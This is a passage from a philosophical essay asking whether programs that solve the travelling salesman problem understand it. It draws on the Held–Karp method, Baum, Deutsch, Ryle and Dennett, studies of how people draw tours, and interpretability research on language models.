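A counting argument supports a modest form of the reply for tours. A program of a million bits can store the answers to about 55,000 of the grid maps, at 18 bits each. If it finds the shortest tour on nearly all 3 × 10³³ of them, stored answers can explain almost none of its success, so it must use some regularity that connects maps with their shortest tours. One regularity is that rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change which tour is shortest. A designer who knows this can store one answer for each group of up to eight equivalent maps, which makes the table nearly eight times smaller, but needs more facts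 about tours to shrink it much further.

Searle's critics need much more than this, because using a regularity is not the same as having concepts or being able to reason. Aaronson finds their reply extremely interesting, since it suggests that a compact program could be sentient while an exponentially large one with exactly the same behaviour was not, but he declines to take a position on it. He concludes only that anyone who thinks no computer could pass Turing's test has to argue about resources, because a finite table could pass it in principle.

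### Could the table understand after all?

McDermott thinks people dismiss the table too quickly because they look at the simple routine that searches it, when they should consider the table as a whole. If cognitive science someday produced a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could work out in advance the model's reply to every possible input, and keep simplifying the program until only a table of replies was left. Programmers routinely have calculations replaced by their results in this way on a small scale. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the model, because the table is the same program in an optimised form. He doesn't claim to have shown that such a table would be intelligent, only that nobody can rule it out.

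The argument has an awkward consequence for tours. One program could fill the tour table by trying all 181,440 tours of each map, and another could use a cleverer method. If both settle ties by the same rule, the two tables will be identical. Someone who thinks that only the cleverer program understands the problem, and that a table inherits its program's understanding, must say that only one of these identical tables understands the TSP. Dretske's view that content depends on a state's history led to a similar difficulty.

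More plausibly, understanding can be lost when a program is turned into a table. The cleverer method helped fill the table, but nothing in the finished table depends on it. McDermott was writing about conversation, and his argument may be stronger there because the original model might have beliefs and memories.

He also mentions Dowe and Hájek's proposal to limit programs taking Turing's test to a reasonable size, so that they have to compress their information about the world. This would exclude the table but not every program that lacks understanding, as the TSP makes particularly clear.

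### A short program that tries every tour

An exhaustive search needs only a few lines of code. It measures every tour and keeps the shortest. It works for any number of cities and any table of distances, and its answer is always right. It is also easy to adapt. If the bakery must come before the school, the program can skip the tours that break this rule.

Kolmogorov complexity, one standard measure of compactness, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, however much time and memory the program uses. The giant table is tiny by this measure, because a few more lines could make the exhaustive search run through every map on the grid and reproduce the table. These lines contain little more than the definition of the problem, and the program checks a tour that zigzags across the country in the same way as one that follows the coast. If understanding were only compression,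 this program would understand the TSP about as well as anything could.

Checking every possible tour becomes too slow as the number of cities grows. At a billion tours a second, it takes less than a thousandth of a second for 10 cities, about two years for 20, and nearly 10 million years for 25.

Aaronson discusses a case in number theory where having a short description of a number likewise doesn't amount to knowing it. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" describes a larger one, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would call it a known prime. He suggests that the difference is whether we have an efficient way to get the digits from the description. Similarly, "the length of the shortest tour of the 81,998 Korean bars" described a definite number long before anyone knew what it was.

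### The Held–Karp method

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that can be written almost as briefly as exhaustive search but runs much faster. It relies on the fact that the best way to finish a tour depends on which cities the salesman has visited and where he is now, but not on the order of the earlier visits.

The clerk's table in the previous section gives an example. A driver who starts at stop 1 and visits stops 2 and 3 before stop 4 can go 1–2–3–4, which takes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 km, or 1–3–2–4, which takes 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 km. Whatever comes after stop 4 would be the same in both cases, so the method can discard the longer route. This saves much more work when there are many cities. If a driver has visited nine particular cities and then arrived at a tenth, there are 362,880 possible orders for the nine, and the method keeps only the shortest.

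To state it exactly, let D(S, j) be the length of the shortest route that starts at city 1, visits every city in the set S once, and ends at city j, which belongs to S. If S contains only j, this is just the distance from 1 to j. For larger sets,

D(S, j) = the smallest value of D(S without j, i) + c(i, j),

where i runs through the other cities in S and c(i, j) is the distance from i to j. The method computes these values for all sets of one city, then for all sets of two, and so on. When S contains every city except the start, it adds the distance home from each possible last city and takes the smallest total.

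This method takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which would take less than half a second at a billion steps a second. Exhaustive search would take two years at the same speed. For 40 cities the method would take about 20 days and have to store around 10 trillion values. For 60 cities it would take more than 100,000 years.

Both programs are compact and both always find the shortest tour, so neither compactness nor accuracy can explain the difference between them. The Held–Karp method relies on a fact about the problem that exhaustive search ignores. Suppose that the time from one stop to the next also depends on the stop before, perhaps because turning the van round takes a while. The order of the earlier visits now matters a little, and the Held–Karp method has to keep separate values for each possible pair of last stops. Exhaustive search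 only needs the right way to add up the times. So a method can be very general simply because it uses very little information about the structure of the problem.

Sometimes a person can do better than either program by noticing a pattern. Suppose 25 cities form a 5 × 5 grid with 1 km between neighbours, and someone asks whether there is a tour of 25 km. Every step of such a tour would have to be exactly 1 km. If the cities are coloured black and white like a chessboard, each 1-km step changes colour, so the tour must visit as many black cities as white ones. No such tour exists, because 25 is odd. The Held–Karp method would need about 20 seconds to reach the same answer, and exhaustive search nearly 10 million years. The colouring argument also settles the same question for a grid of 101 × 101 cities, which is too large for either program.

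Aaronson's similar example is a logical formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. People can see at once that the formula is false, but the standard programs of the time tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. He cautions that anyone who concludes from this that computers can't find such patterns has to say what counts as a pattern and why no efficient program could detect it.

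### What efficiency can mean for the TSP

Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time is limited by a fixed power of the instance's size. No known exact method for the TSP, including Held–Karp, meets this standard. If understanding required an efficient exact method, then nobody understands the TSP and probably nobody ever will. That requirement seems too strict, since people have learned a great deal about short tours.

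The standard is also a convention, although Aaronson thinks it has matched practical experience remarkably well. He points out that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though only the second counts as efficient.

Šekrst and Skansi suggest avoiding the difficulty by leaving the TSP out of the discussion. They think a fast method for an NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP) would matter for the philosophy of mind because people could use it on many other problems, whereas a fast way to find shortest tours seems irrelevant. But anyone who could quickly find the shortest tour could also quickly say whether a tour under 1,000 km exists, and that yes-or-no question is NP-complete. A fast method for the TSP would therefore be just as widely useful.

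A better option is to ask for good tours instead of perfect ones. Efficiency then means little without a standard of quality, because a program that visits the cities in the order in which they are listed is extremely fast and extremely short. With straight-line distances, one fast method comes with a guarantee:

1. Find the shortest network of lines that connects all the cities.
2. Walk all the way round this network, using each line twice.
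3. Visit the cities in the order in which the walk first reaches them, going straight from each to the next.

The network can't be longer than the shortest tour, since a tour with one edge removed also connects all the cities. The walk is twice as long as the network, and the shortcuts in the last step never add length, so the resulting tour has an optimality gap of at most 100%. LKH does much better in practice, usually getting within a fraction of a per cent of the shortest tour, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for it.

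One can also require efficiency only on the maps people want to solve. Concorde has no good guarantee on its running time, yet it solved the Korean instance. The result depends on which maps are tested, as the comparisons between EAX and LKH showed.

The most useful standard for comparing solvers is probably whether a program too small to have stored the answers can find tours close to the shortest, in a reasonable time, on a stated kind of map. EAX and LKH meet this standard on many kinds of map. The giant table is too large to meet it, and exhaustive search is too slow on more than a few cities. Meeting the standard is good evidence that a program exploits something real about tours, but it doesn't show what that is.

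### Baum's theory of meaning as compact structure

In *What is Thought?*, the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum (2004) bases a theory of mind on compactness. He proposes that meaning is the computational exploitation of the world's compact underlying structure. He argues that a compact program can behave effectively in a great many situations only by reusing code, which forces it to consist of modules that correspond to real concepts. He thinks the compact program for the human mind is mostly in the DNA, and he compares DNA to source code and the brain to the running program.

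The theory starts from a result in computational learning theory that makes Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, mathematically precise. A version for tours goes as follows. Say that a program passes on a map if its tour is within 1% of the shortest, and call the program bad if it fails on more than 1% of maps of a certain kind. A bad program passes on 70,000 randomly drawn maps of that kind with a probability of at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, so the probability that any bad one among them passes every time is at most

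2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003.

If a search finds a 1,000-bit program that passes on all 70,000 test maps, the program is very likely to work on at least 99% of new ones. For something as long as the giant table, the same calculation would require more test maps than there are maps on the grid.

This result applies only to new maps of the same kind. It doesn't cover larger maps, clustered maps or new rules, the cases where it would be most useful to know whether a solver understands the problem. Baum presents the large step from this theorem to a theory of meaning as a conjecture. A critic can accept every theorem about generalisation in this narrow sense and still deny that people generalise in the same way when they apply an idea to an unfamiliar situation.

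Evolved heuristics also fit the theorem poorly. Hottung and colleagues penalised each line of code, so their search favoured short programs, but it tested them on only 64 instances, too few for a bound of this kind to guarantee anything about programs of that length. Their heuristic nevertheless worked on instances with four times as many customers. A likelier reason than its shortness is that the language model drew on ideas researchers had already tried on many kinds of instance, such as removing customers who are near each other.

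### Does evolution understand what it is doing?

Baum's later paper, *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (2008), defines understanding a domain as the ability to rapidly produce programs for new problems in it. The definition gives different results for a heuristic and for the search that found it.

Whether a heuristic understands the TSP depends on what counts as a new problem. If each map is a new problem and a tour counts as a very simple program, then 2-opt and LKH both understand the TSP, and exhaustive search understands it for up to about a dozen cities. But Baum contrasts programs that understand with ordinary ones, which deal only with contingencies that someone planned for. This suggests that a new problem should be one that adds something like delivery deadlines or optional stops. A tour heuristic produces no program for such problems, so it doesn't understand routing in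 this sense, however short its tours are.

A search that evolves heuristics does better. Once someone had described each new problem and written its scoring function, Hottung and colleagues' search produced heuristics for deliveries with time windows and for vehicles that may skip customers. It is less clear whether it did so rapidly, because Baum doesn't say how fast is fast enough. Testing one candidate heuristic on the capacitated problem took about 21 minutes of running time, and a search tested many. The search is quick compared with decades of research on routing, but slow compared with an expert who immediately sees that a customer with an early deadline has to come near the start of the route.

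Baum also applies the definition to biological evolution and concludes that evolution understands. His evidence is that random mutations often produce something functional. A single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings in place of its halteres, the small organs behind the wings, or legs in place of antennae. He attributes this to how compactly the genome encodes a body. As a limb's bones grow, muscle cells attach to them, nerves grow towards muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that need oxygen, so the genome needs no separate plan for every muscle, nerve and blood vessel. If a mutation changes a bone, the rest adapts. Evolution therefore searches among bodies that mostly work rather than among random arrangements of tissue.

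In the airport example, the genetic algorithm mutates a tour by swapping two cities, which always gives another tour. By Baum's reasoning, the algorithm searches only meaningful candidates, but it does so because a programmer designed it that way. Biological evolution had to find its own encoding. If evolution deserves credit for understanding for that reason, an ordinary genetic algorithm does not deserve the same credit.

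By contrast, when a language model mutates a program, its changes usually make some sense. That ability comes from training on code that people wrote, and the evolutionary loop only uses it. So under Baum's definition, most of the understanding in such a system seems to belong to the model and the people who set up the problem.

Some will reject the definition because it implies that evolution understands its problems, even though evolution doesn't represent them or foresee anything. Baum accepts this implication, and his definition is at least clear enough to test. But the implication is in tension with his claim that simulating evolution directly is hopeless because the real process went through some 10⁴⁴ creatures. A process that needs so many attempts doesn't sound rapid. He could answer that finding the compact encoding was slow and that new adaptations came quickly afterwards, which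 would mean that evolution came to understand its problems only gradually.

Baum also argues that people can't build an understanding program by hand because finding compact programs of the right kind is NP-hard. This argument is weak. The TSP is NP-hard too, yet people wrote LKH and Concorde by hand, and those programs handled 81,998 stops. To show that people can't write a mind, Baum would first have to state that task as a formal problem, and most of the dispute would then be about whether he had stated it correctly.

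Baum planned for people to guide an automatic system by naming useful concepts and supplying examples, while the system wrote the detailed code. Part of this plan came from earlier work in which Baum and Durdanovic (2000) evolved an artificial economy of program modules, designed to credit each module for its contribution. Assigning such credit remains a problem in evolved heuristics, as Yu and colleagues found when they assembled a solver from individually better parts.

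### Is a shorter description an explanation?

Even if a compact program captures some structure in a problem, a short description need not explain anything. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen consider this point settled in *Understanding non-modular functionality*. They cite Barnes's observation that nobody has given a positive argument for equating understanding with economy of information, and James Woodward's argument that some economical descriptions are plainly not explanations. Classifying an animal as a bird lets someone infer many of its properties from one word, but it doesn't explain why the animal has them. Standard statistical summaries also condense data without explaining them.

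Barnes's point only shifts the burden of proof, but Woodward's is harder to answer, and it applies to tours. Suppose someone measures the shortest tours of many maps with randomly placed cities and finds that with four times as many cities in the same area, the shortest tour is about twice as long. This simple rule replaces a long list of measurements and predicts new ones fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the tour doubles. It doubles because neighbouring cities are now about half as far apart, and four times as many steps of half the length make twice the distance. Someone who knows this can see that the rule will fail if all the cities lie along one straight road, where extra cities between the two ends add nothing to the tour.

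The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld nevertheless argues that understanding is compression, provided the compressed information is mentally useful. A person who understands something has a small core representation and can generate from it the information they need. On this view, knowing the few lines that specify exhaustive search isn't enough for understanding, because nobody can use them to work out the shortest tour of 25 cities in a lifetime. The chessboard argument does qualify, since a person can quickly derive from it an answer for every grid with an odd number of cities.

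Wilkenfeld's view can also handle the rule about random cities. Its defender can say that the reason behind the rule is better compression than the rule itself, because it yields both the rule and its exception. Yet the reason takes more words to state. It seems to be better because of the range of questions it answers, with brevity mattering mainly because people can keep only so much in mind. If so, usefulness matters most in this account, and compression is a means to it.

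Wilkenfeld's condition also raises the question of whose mind must be able to use the compressed information. Hottung and colleagues' best heuristic captures a good deal about vehicle routing in a modest amount of code, and a computer can use it to plan routes for thousands of customers. But even experts who read the code would probably have to run it to tell how changing one of its probabilities would affect the routes.

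## Does understanding require an explanation?

Someone who can explain why a heuristic works can sometimes predict the effect of a change without testing it. The rule that a tour should not cross itself is a simple example of what an explanation adds.

### Why the shortest tour never crosses itself

Half of the proof is in the first section. When the edges a–b and x–y of a tour in the plane cross, the edges a–x and b–y are shorter in total, because they go straight between points that the old edges connect through the crossing point. This step relies on the triangle inequality, the fact that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going straight.

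The proof that the shortest tour has no crossings must also show that the exchange can always leave a single tour. There are two ways to reconnect the four cities: a–x with b–y, or a–y with b–x. One gives a single tour and the other gives two separate loops, depending on the order in which the original tour visits the cities. By the same argument, both pairs are shorter than the old one, so whichever pair gives a tour gives a shorter tour. The shortest tour therefore has no crossings.

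The proof also shows that a procedure that keeps removing crossings must eventually stop. Removing one crossing can create others, but the tour gets shorter each time, so the procedure never returns to an earlier tour, and the number of tours is finite.

### A toll on one side of the square

Take the square from the first section, with corners A, B, C and D in order and sides of length 1. The tour round the outside cost 4, and the crossing tour A–C–B–D–A cost 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Suppose the council puts a toll on the road between A and B that raises its cost from 1 to 5. The outside tour then costs 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The crossing tour doesn't use that road and still costs 4.83. The only other tour, A–B–D–C–A, costs about 8.83, so the crossing tour is now the cheapest.

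A procedure that only removes crossings would replace the diagonals A–C and B–D with A–B and C–D, turning a tour costing 4.83 into one costing 8. It would then stop, because no crossings remain. A person who had learned only the rule would make the same mistake. Someone who knows the proof can see the problem before trying any tour. The proof relies on the road A–B costing less than the route from A to B through the centre of the square, which costs √2, or about 1.41. That is no longer true, so the proof no longer supports the rule.

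A rule may still give the right answer when the reason for it no longer holds. If the road costs t, the outside tour costs 3 + t, so the crossing tour is better only when t is more than about 1.83. When t is between 1.41 and 1.83, the triangle inequality fails for A and B, but the saving on C and D makes up for it. The proof therefore shows when the rule is no longer guaranteed to work, but finding out when it fails takes a little more arithmetic.

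Ordinary 2-opt handles the toll correctly although it contains no explanation. Starting from the outside tour, it compares the cost of A–B and C–D (6) with the cost of the two diagonals (2.83) and switches to the diagonals. So a program can handle a change in conditions if it reads the numbers that changed. But someone has to know which programs do this, and a planner who understands why crossings are usually bad can choose 2-opt over the crossing remover for a city with tolls without testing either.

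### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen adopt an account that takes understanding to be the ability the planner has. Part of this account comes from earlier work by Petri Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, who treat understanding as a public matter. We judge whether people understand something by what they can do and whether they reason about it correctly. Mental processes make this possible, but we don't need to know about them to say whether someone understands.

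The other part comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his theory, an explanation shows how one quantity depends on others, so anyone who grasps it can say what would have happened if those others had been different. To understand a phenomenon is then to draw correct conclusions about its possible states as well as its actual one. In the toll example, the dependence is

cost of the best tour = the smaller of 3 + t and 2 + 2√2.

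With this formula, a person can say that the best tour would cost 4.5 if the road cost 1.5, and that raising the road's cost from 5 to 50 would change nothing. Someone who knows only that the best tour costs 4.83 today can't draw either conclusion.

This criterion is still behavioural, but it applies to inferences as well as tours. The distinction is less clear when a user can rerun the solver with different numbers. An exhaustive search of the three tours answers every question of the form "what if the road cost t?" as reliably as the formula does. If that were enough, exhaustive search would understand small maps perfectly, the same awkward consequence that followed from equating understanding with compactness.

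The formula is better than exhaustive search for general questions, such as whether the outside tour could become the best again at some very high toll. Exhaustive search can check one toll after another without settling this, whereas the formula shows that the answer is no. Similarly, no number of solved maps proves that a shortest tour in the plane never crosses itself. An explanation therefore seems to answer whole families of what-if questions, which a solver helps its user answer one at a time.

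Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen add that the limits of understanding depend on who is reasoning. If people can keep only about seven items in working memory, that limits how complex their inferences can be. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also require modularity, which roughly means that it must be possible to trace the effects of a local change.

By this criterion, whether an evolved heuristic understands depends on what the questions are about. A user can run it to find out roughly how the routes would change if a customer ordered twice as much, though the heuristic's error may hide a small difference. The program can't answer questions about why its rules work. Hottung and colleagues could say how much longer the routes would be without a particular step because they had tried removing it, so they had some understanding of the heuristic, which it lacked.

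### Deutsch and Popper on knowledge that nobody has

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch holds that people and biological evolution both create knowledge by varying what exists and selecting among the variants, but that only people create explanations. In his view, the knowledge in genes consists of rules of thumb that work in conditions like those they evolved in but don't explain why they work.

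Deutsch thinks a good explanation is hard to vary, because each part is needed to account for the facts. The no-crossing proof fits this description, since it fails without the triangle inequality. The evolved heuristic for vehicle routing does not fit it, because the heuristic adds a near neighbour with a probability of 60% and would probably do about as well with 58%.

He also says that explanations can have reach, meaning that they solve problems other than the ones people devised them for. The argument about crossings, for example, also applies when someone has to pair up 20 points on a map so that the lines joining the pairs have the least total length. No two of those lines can cross, for the same reason as before. A crossing remover that evolved on tours would be no use here until somebody rewrote it.

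But rules without explanations can have reach too. Hottung and colleagues' heuristic worked on much larger instances than the ones it evolved on. Deutsch himself gives the example of the genetic code, which evolved in very simple organisms and could later specify complicated animals. So reach alone doesn't distinguish explanations from rules of thumb. A better distinction is that someone with an explanation can often tell in advance where the reach will end, as the toll example showed.

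Deutsch's view that knowledge can exist in genes comes from Karl Popper's idea of knowledge without a knower. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper imagines a computer that prints a book of logarithms. He argues that even the figures nobody ever looks up are knowledge in an objective sense, provided that somebody could in principle make sense of them. By this standard, an evolved heuristic can contain knowledge about routes even if no one has read the code. Good results on new maps are direct evidence for this claim, which is much easier to defend than the claim that the heuristic understands routing.

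Popper also compared an amoeba with Einstein. Both learn by trying things and eliminating errors, but the amoeba may die with its errors, whereas Einstein can write down a theory and look for its faults. A genetic algorithm for tours works like the amoeba, because it discards long tours without recording what was wrong with them. A language model that criticises earlier programs in writing, as in ReEvo, looks more like Einstein. Yet ReEvo had the largest average gap of the five frameworks that Zhu and colleagues compared, so written criticism evidently doesn't guarantee that the next program will be better.

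Deutsch doubts that experiments in artificial evolution have created any knowledge, since the programmers may have supplied it when they set up the experiments. This worry is serious for evolved routing heuristics, because much of their content comes from their designers and the language model's training data. But Hottung and colleagues' heuristic did slightly better than SISRs, and some of that improvement probably came from combinations and settings that nobody had chosen in advance.

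### Ryle and Dennett on skill without theory

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gives a reason not to require an explanation every time. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the assumption that people act intelligently by first thinking of a rule and then applying it. People can think of rules well or badly, since they might pick one that doesn't fit the case. If doing this well required thinking of a second rule first, that would require a third, and so on, and nobody could begin. Some intelligent action must therefore come from knowing how to do something, without a prior theory.

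The argument applies to the toll as well. A planner may know the no-crossing proof and still fail to notice that the toll affects it. A rule about when to check the proof wouldn't solve this, because the planner would still have to notice when to use that rule. So a person who has the explanation also needs a skill that the explanation doesn't supply.

Ryle considered understanding to be part of knowing how. To follow what a chess player is doing, for example, one needs some ability to play chess. But he didn't think reliable performance was enough for intelligence, since a clock keeps good time and a trained seal does its tricks, and we call neither intelligent. He contrasted habits, in which each performance copies the one before, with skills that a person adapts and keeps improving. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks uses skill, watching each step and staying ready to change course.

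A finished tour heuristic is somewhere between habit and skill, as Ryle distinguishes them. Its steps depend on the map, so it doesn't simply repeat itself, but ordinary 2-opt is no better after a thousand maps than after one. The solver of Yu and colleagues is a little closer to skill, because it records which operators have worked during a run and favours those.

Daniel Dennett argues in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that evolution and computers both produce what he calls competence without comprehension. He compares a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, which looks similar. Gaudí had plans and reasons, whereas no termite has any idea of the whole structure. Dennett still thinks there are reasons for the mound's shape. He calls these free-floating rationales, because they explain why a design survived although nobody had them in mind.

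An evolved heuristic can have reasons of this kind. Removing near neighbours together lets them change places without making the vehicles travel far, which is probably why programs with this step survived. The reason would hold even if no programmer or language model had stated it. Researchers can discover it the way biologists discover what an organ is for.

Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of many competences rather than being a separate ingredient, but he doesn't conclude that a termite comprehends its mound. On this view, giving reasons is a further competence, along with spotting a failed assumption or transferring an idea to a new problem. Deutsch would agree that termites can't explain anything, but he and Dennett disagree about whether the ability to explain differs in kind from other abilities. We don't have to settle that disagreement to say which of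 these further competences a solver has, and evolved tour heuristics have few of them.

### How people draw tours by eye

People can be asked both to draw tours and to talk about them, so studying them is a useful way to test whether skill and explanation go together. In early experiments from the 1990s, participants drew tours of 10 and 20 points that were close to the best known and about ten times better than those of three well-known heuristics. On average, their tours were better than 99.9% of random tours. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the best 0.1% of tours of 20 points still includes about 6 × 10¹³ tours. The layouts were quite restricted, so these experiments may overstate how well people do on arbitrary maps.

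Dry, Lee and colleagues later found that the time people take on maps of 10 to 120 cities grows roughly in proportion to the number of cities. If the growth were strictly proportional, 120 cities would take 12 times as long as 10, while the exact Held–Karp method would need about 10³⁵ times as many steps. People don't guarantee the shortest tour, though, so a quick heuristic is a fairer comparison. MacGregor notes that one such heuristic, always going to the nearest unvisited point, gives worse tours than people draw and easily produces crossings, which are rare in human tours.

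Psychologists disagree about how people solve the travelling salesman problem. In *Convex hull or crossing avoidance?*, MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod consider two explanations. One is that people start from the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points, and work the inner points into it. The other is that they simply avoid crossings. The two are hard to tell apart, because a tour without crossings always visits the points on the outline in order. If it skipped one and cut through the middle, it would leave unvisited points on both sides of its path and have to cross that path to reach them all.

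Only tours with crossings can therefore show whether people follow the outline for its own sake. Seven experiments produced 1,826 tours. Of these, 117 had crossings, and only 45 of those 117 visited the outer points in order. This result gives little support to the first explanation, but it is also weak evidence against it, because people may draw a crossing when their usual method has gone wrong.

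In 16 of the 117 tours, the participant curved a line around another to avoid touching it. Some of these people may have thought that the task forbade crossings. A detour makes the route longer, so they were applying the rule without regard to its purpose, much as a program that only removes crossings does. Participants in two other studies could say something about their methods, but their descriptions gave some support to both explanations and so haven't settled which method people use.

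*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, a talk from October 2025, proposes that people divide the points into clusters, find a path through each and then join the paths. It reports an experiment in which participants clustered the points and also drew a tour of them. On 52% of trials, the tour perfectly followed the participant's own clusters. This is some evidence for the proposal, but a short tour will often finish one cluster before going to the next, however the person found it.

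Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman*, found that people also improved with practice when they could repeat a problem and received feedback. But after too many trials, they became worse at telling good edges from bad ones. Acuña and Parada suggest that the participants had run out of ideas. Up to that point, drawing tours looks like a skill in Ryle's sense, since people learn from doing it.

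None of this shows whether the participants knew why crossings are bad. An experimenter could find out by marking a toll on one road and asking for the cheapest tour. Someone with only a visual habit would probably keep avoiding crossings, while someone who understood the reason would accept one when it saved money. The participants wouldn't have to explain anything, so a person can meet the what-if criterion for understanding without being able to put that understanding into words.

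### A network that learned a principle

The same approach works for a system that can't talk about its methods, if researchers can look inside it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections. They distinguish three tiers, according to what a model connects:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its strongest values only for that bridge. When researchers turned the feature up far enough, the model claimed to be the bridge.
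- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts and can keep track of changes. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that internal position, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.
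- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. The model stops relying on stored cases and computes the answers with a compact mechanism.

Their main example of the third tier is a small network that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. The training penalised large weights, which favoured a simpler solution over memorising each answer.

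The researchers who examined the network found that it turns each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle. It adds the two angles using the standard formulas for sines and cosines, and the circle takes care of the remainder. It then in effect gives each possible answer c a score that adds up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the answer 14 would score 0.998 in the example, almost as much as 13. With k = 40 it would score −0.61. Combining several values of k makes the right answer stand out.

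This network does more than store answers, and its method is provably correct. But it would fail some what-if tests. If the divisor changes to 97, the answer to 55 + 71 becomes 29. A person who understood the trick would use a circle of 97 steps, but the trained network can't, because its circles are fixed and it has no input for the divisor. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed, from fluid understanding, which lets a system find a new principle for a new kind of problem.

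Evolved heuristics pass the first two tiers rather too easily. The connectivity score in Hottung and colleagues' heuristic picks out customers in tight groups wherever they are on the map, and it affects the order in which they go back into the routes. The program also keeps track of the current routes. But any program with suitable variables does the same. These abilities are less striking than the findings about Othello-GPT, which nobody gave a board, because people gave the heuristic its map and list of routes.

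The third tier is harder. The heuristic works on maps that weren't used during its evolution, so it doesn't rely on stored routes. But Beckmann and Queloz require a principle that connects facts, not just a general procedure. An induction head, for example, completes a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. It works for any content, but they say it falls short of such a principle. The evolved heuristic seems to fall short in a similar way. Its steps apply to any map, but unlike the steps of the Held–Karp method, they don't follow from a fact that makes the resulting routes good.

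Beckmann and Queloz also warn that language models contain a "motley mix" of principled and shallow mechanisms running in parallel. A model may have a mechanism for valid logical inference and still reject a valid argument because its content sounds implausible. Good results alone therefore don't show which mechanism produced them. An evolved heuristic can be just as mixed, with one useful step among others that have little effect or even make the results worse, but researchers can at least read its steps and remove them one at a time.

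### Having a model of the problem

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a less demanding account that applies to any system that makes predictions. A system understands a property of some target, to a greater or lesser degree, if it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system serves as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
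3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model with the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For a routing heuristic, the target is a set of customers on a map, and the property is which routes are short. The program's distances and current routes serve as a model adequate for planning. Running the program gives approximate answers, so the first and fourth conditions are fairly easy to meet.

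Freeborn suggests testing the second condition by changing things that shouldn't matter. Renumbering the customers or turning the map doesn't change the shortest routes, so neither should affect the quality of the program's answers. Most of the evolved rules pass because they use only distances or demand. The rule that sorts customers by their direction from the depot is an exception, because the order depends on which direction counts as zero. With directions running from 0 to 360 degrees, neighbours at 5 and 355 degrees are at opposite ends of the list. Turning the map by 10 degrees puts them at 15 and 5, close together. The program uses this rule only some of the time, so the effect on the routes is probably small.

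The third condition affects which system counts as understanding. The code on its own, like the clerk's table, doesn't determine what its numbers stand for. Freeborn counts the links to the world as part of the system if they are fixed in advance and operate automatically. A planning service that turns addresses into distances and returns routes to drivers could therefore understand something about deliveries, even if the code alone did not.

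People may have built in much of the model. Freeborn discusses this possibility using an imaginary machine that learns the orbit of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations. One version fits curves to the planet's position in the sky and learns nothing about the shape of its orbit. Another has Kepler's geometry built in and only has to find the right numbers, and it gets an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn admits that one can debate whether the learned network understands the orbit or whether the credit belongs to the larger system, including what people built into it, and the same doubt applies to evolved heuristics.

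A good evolved heuristic seems to meet Freeborn's conditions to some degree once it is part of a working planning system. A table of stored answers fails the second condition. However, exhaustive search perfectly meets all four on small maps, so the account doesn't distinguish using insight from trying every route. Freeborn calls the account deliberately thin and leaves causal understanding, which would require correctly predicting the effects of interventions, for later work.

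He also describes a higher ideal, in which a system states its model in suitable symbols, derives it from something more basic and covers many cases with a few principles. He thinks neural networks usually fall short of this and have what he calls fractured understanding, made of pieces that work locally but don't support one another. Evolved programs do better than networks at stating a model in suitable symbols, because their variables are often familiar quantities such as distance and demand. They do no better on the other two criteria. Knowing that removing near neighbours together helps gives little reason to expect that sorting by direction will help, and the heuristic contains no principle from which both would follow.

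## Why are evolved solutions hard for people to explain?

The experts who read Hottung and colleagues' routing heuristic could follow every function in it but could not fully explain why it performs so well. A common explanation for such cases is that evolution builds on whatever already exists, so its designs look unfamiliar. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen think there is a further reason, which would remain even after people got used to the design.

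### The argument from modularity

Their argument has four steps:

1. Understanding a system means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly.
2. To answer such a question, one has to trace what a change in one part does to the rest. People can do this only if the system is modular, meaning that the effects of a local change stay limited or spread in ways that people can follow.
3. Selection acts on how well the whole design performs, so it need not produce modular designs.
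4. Evolution can therefore produce designs that people, without help, cannot understand.

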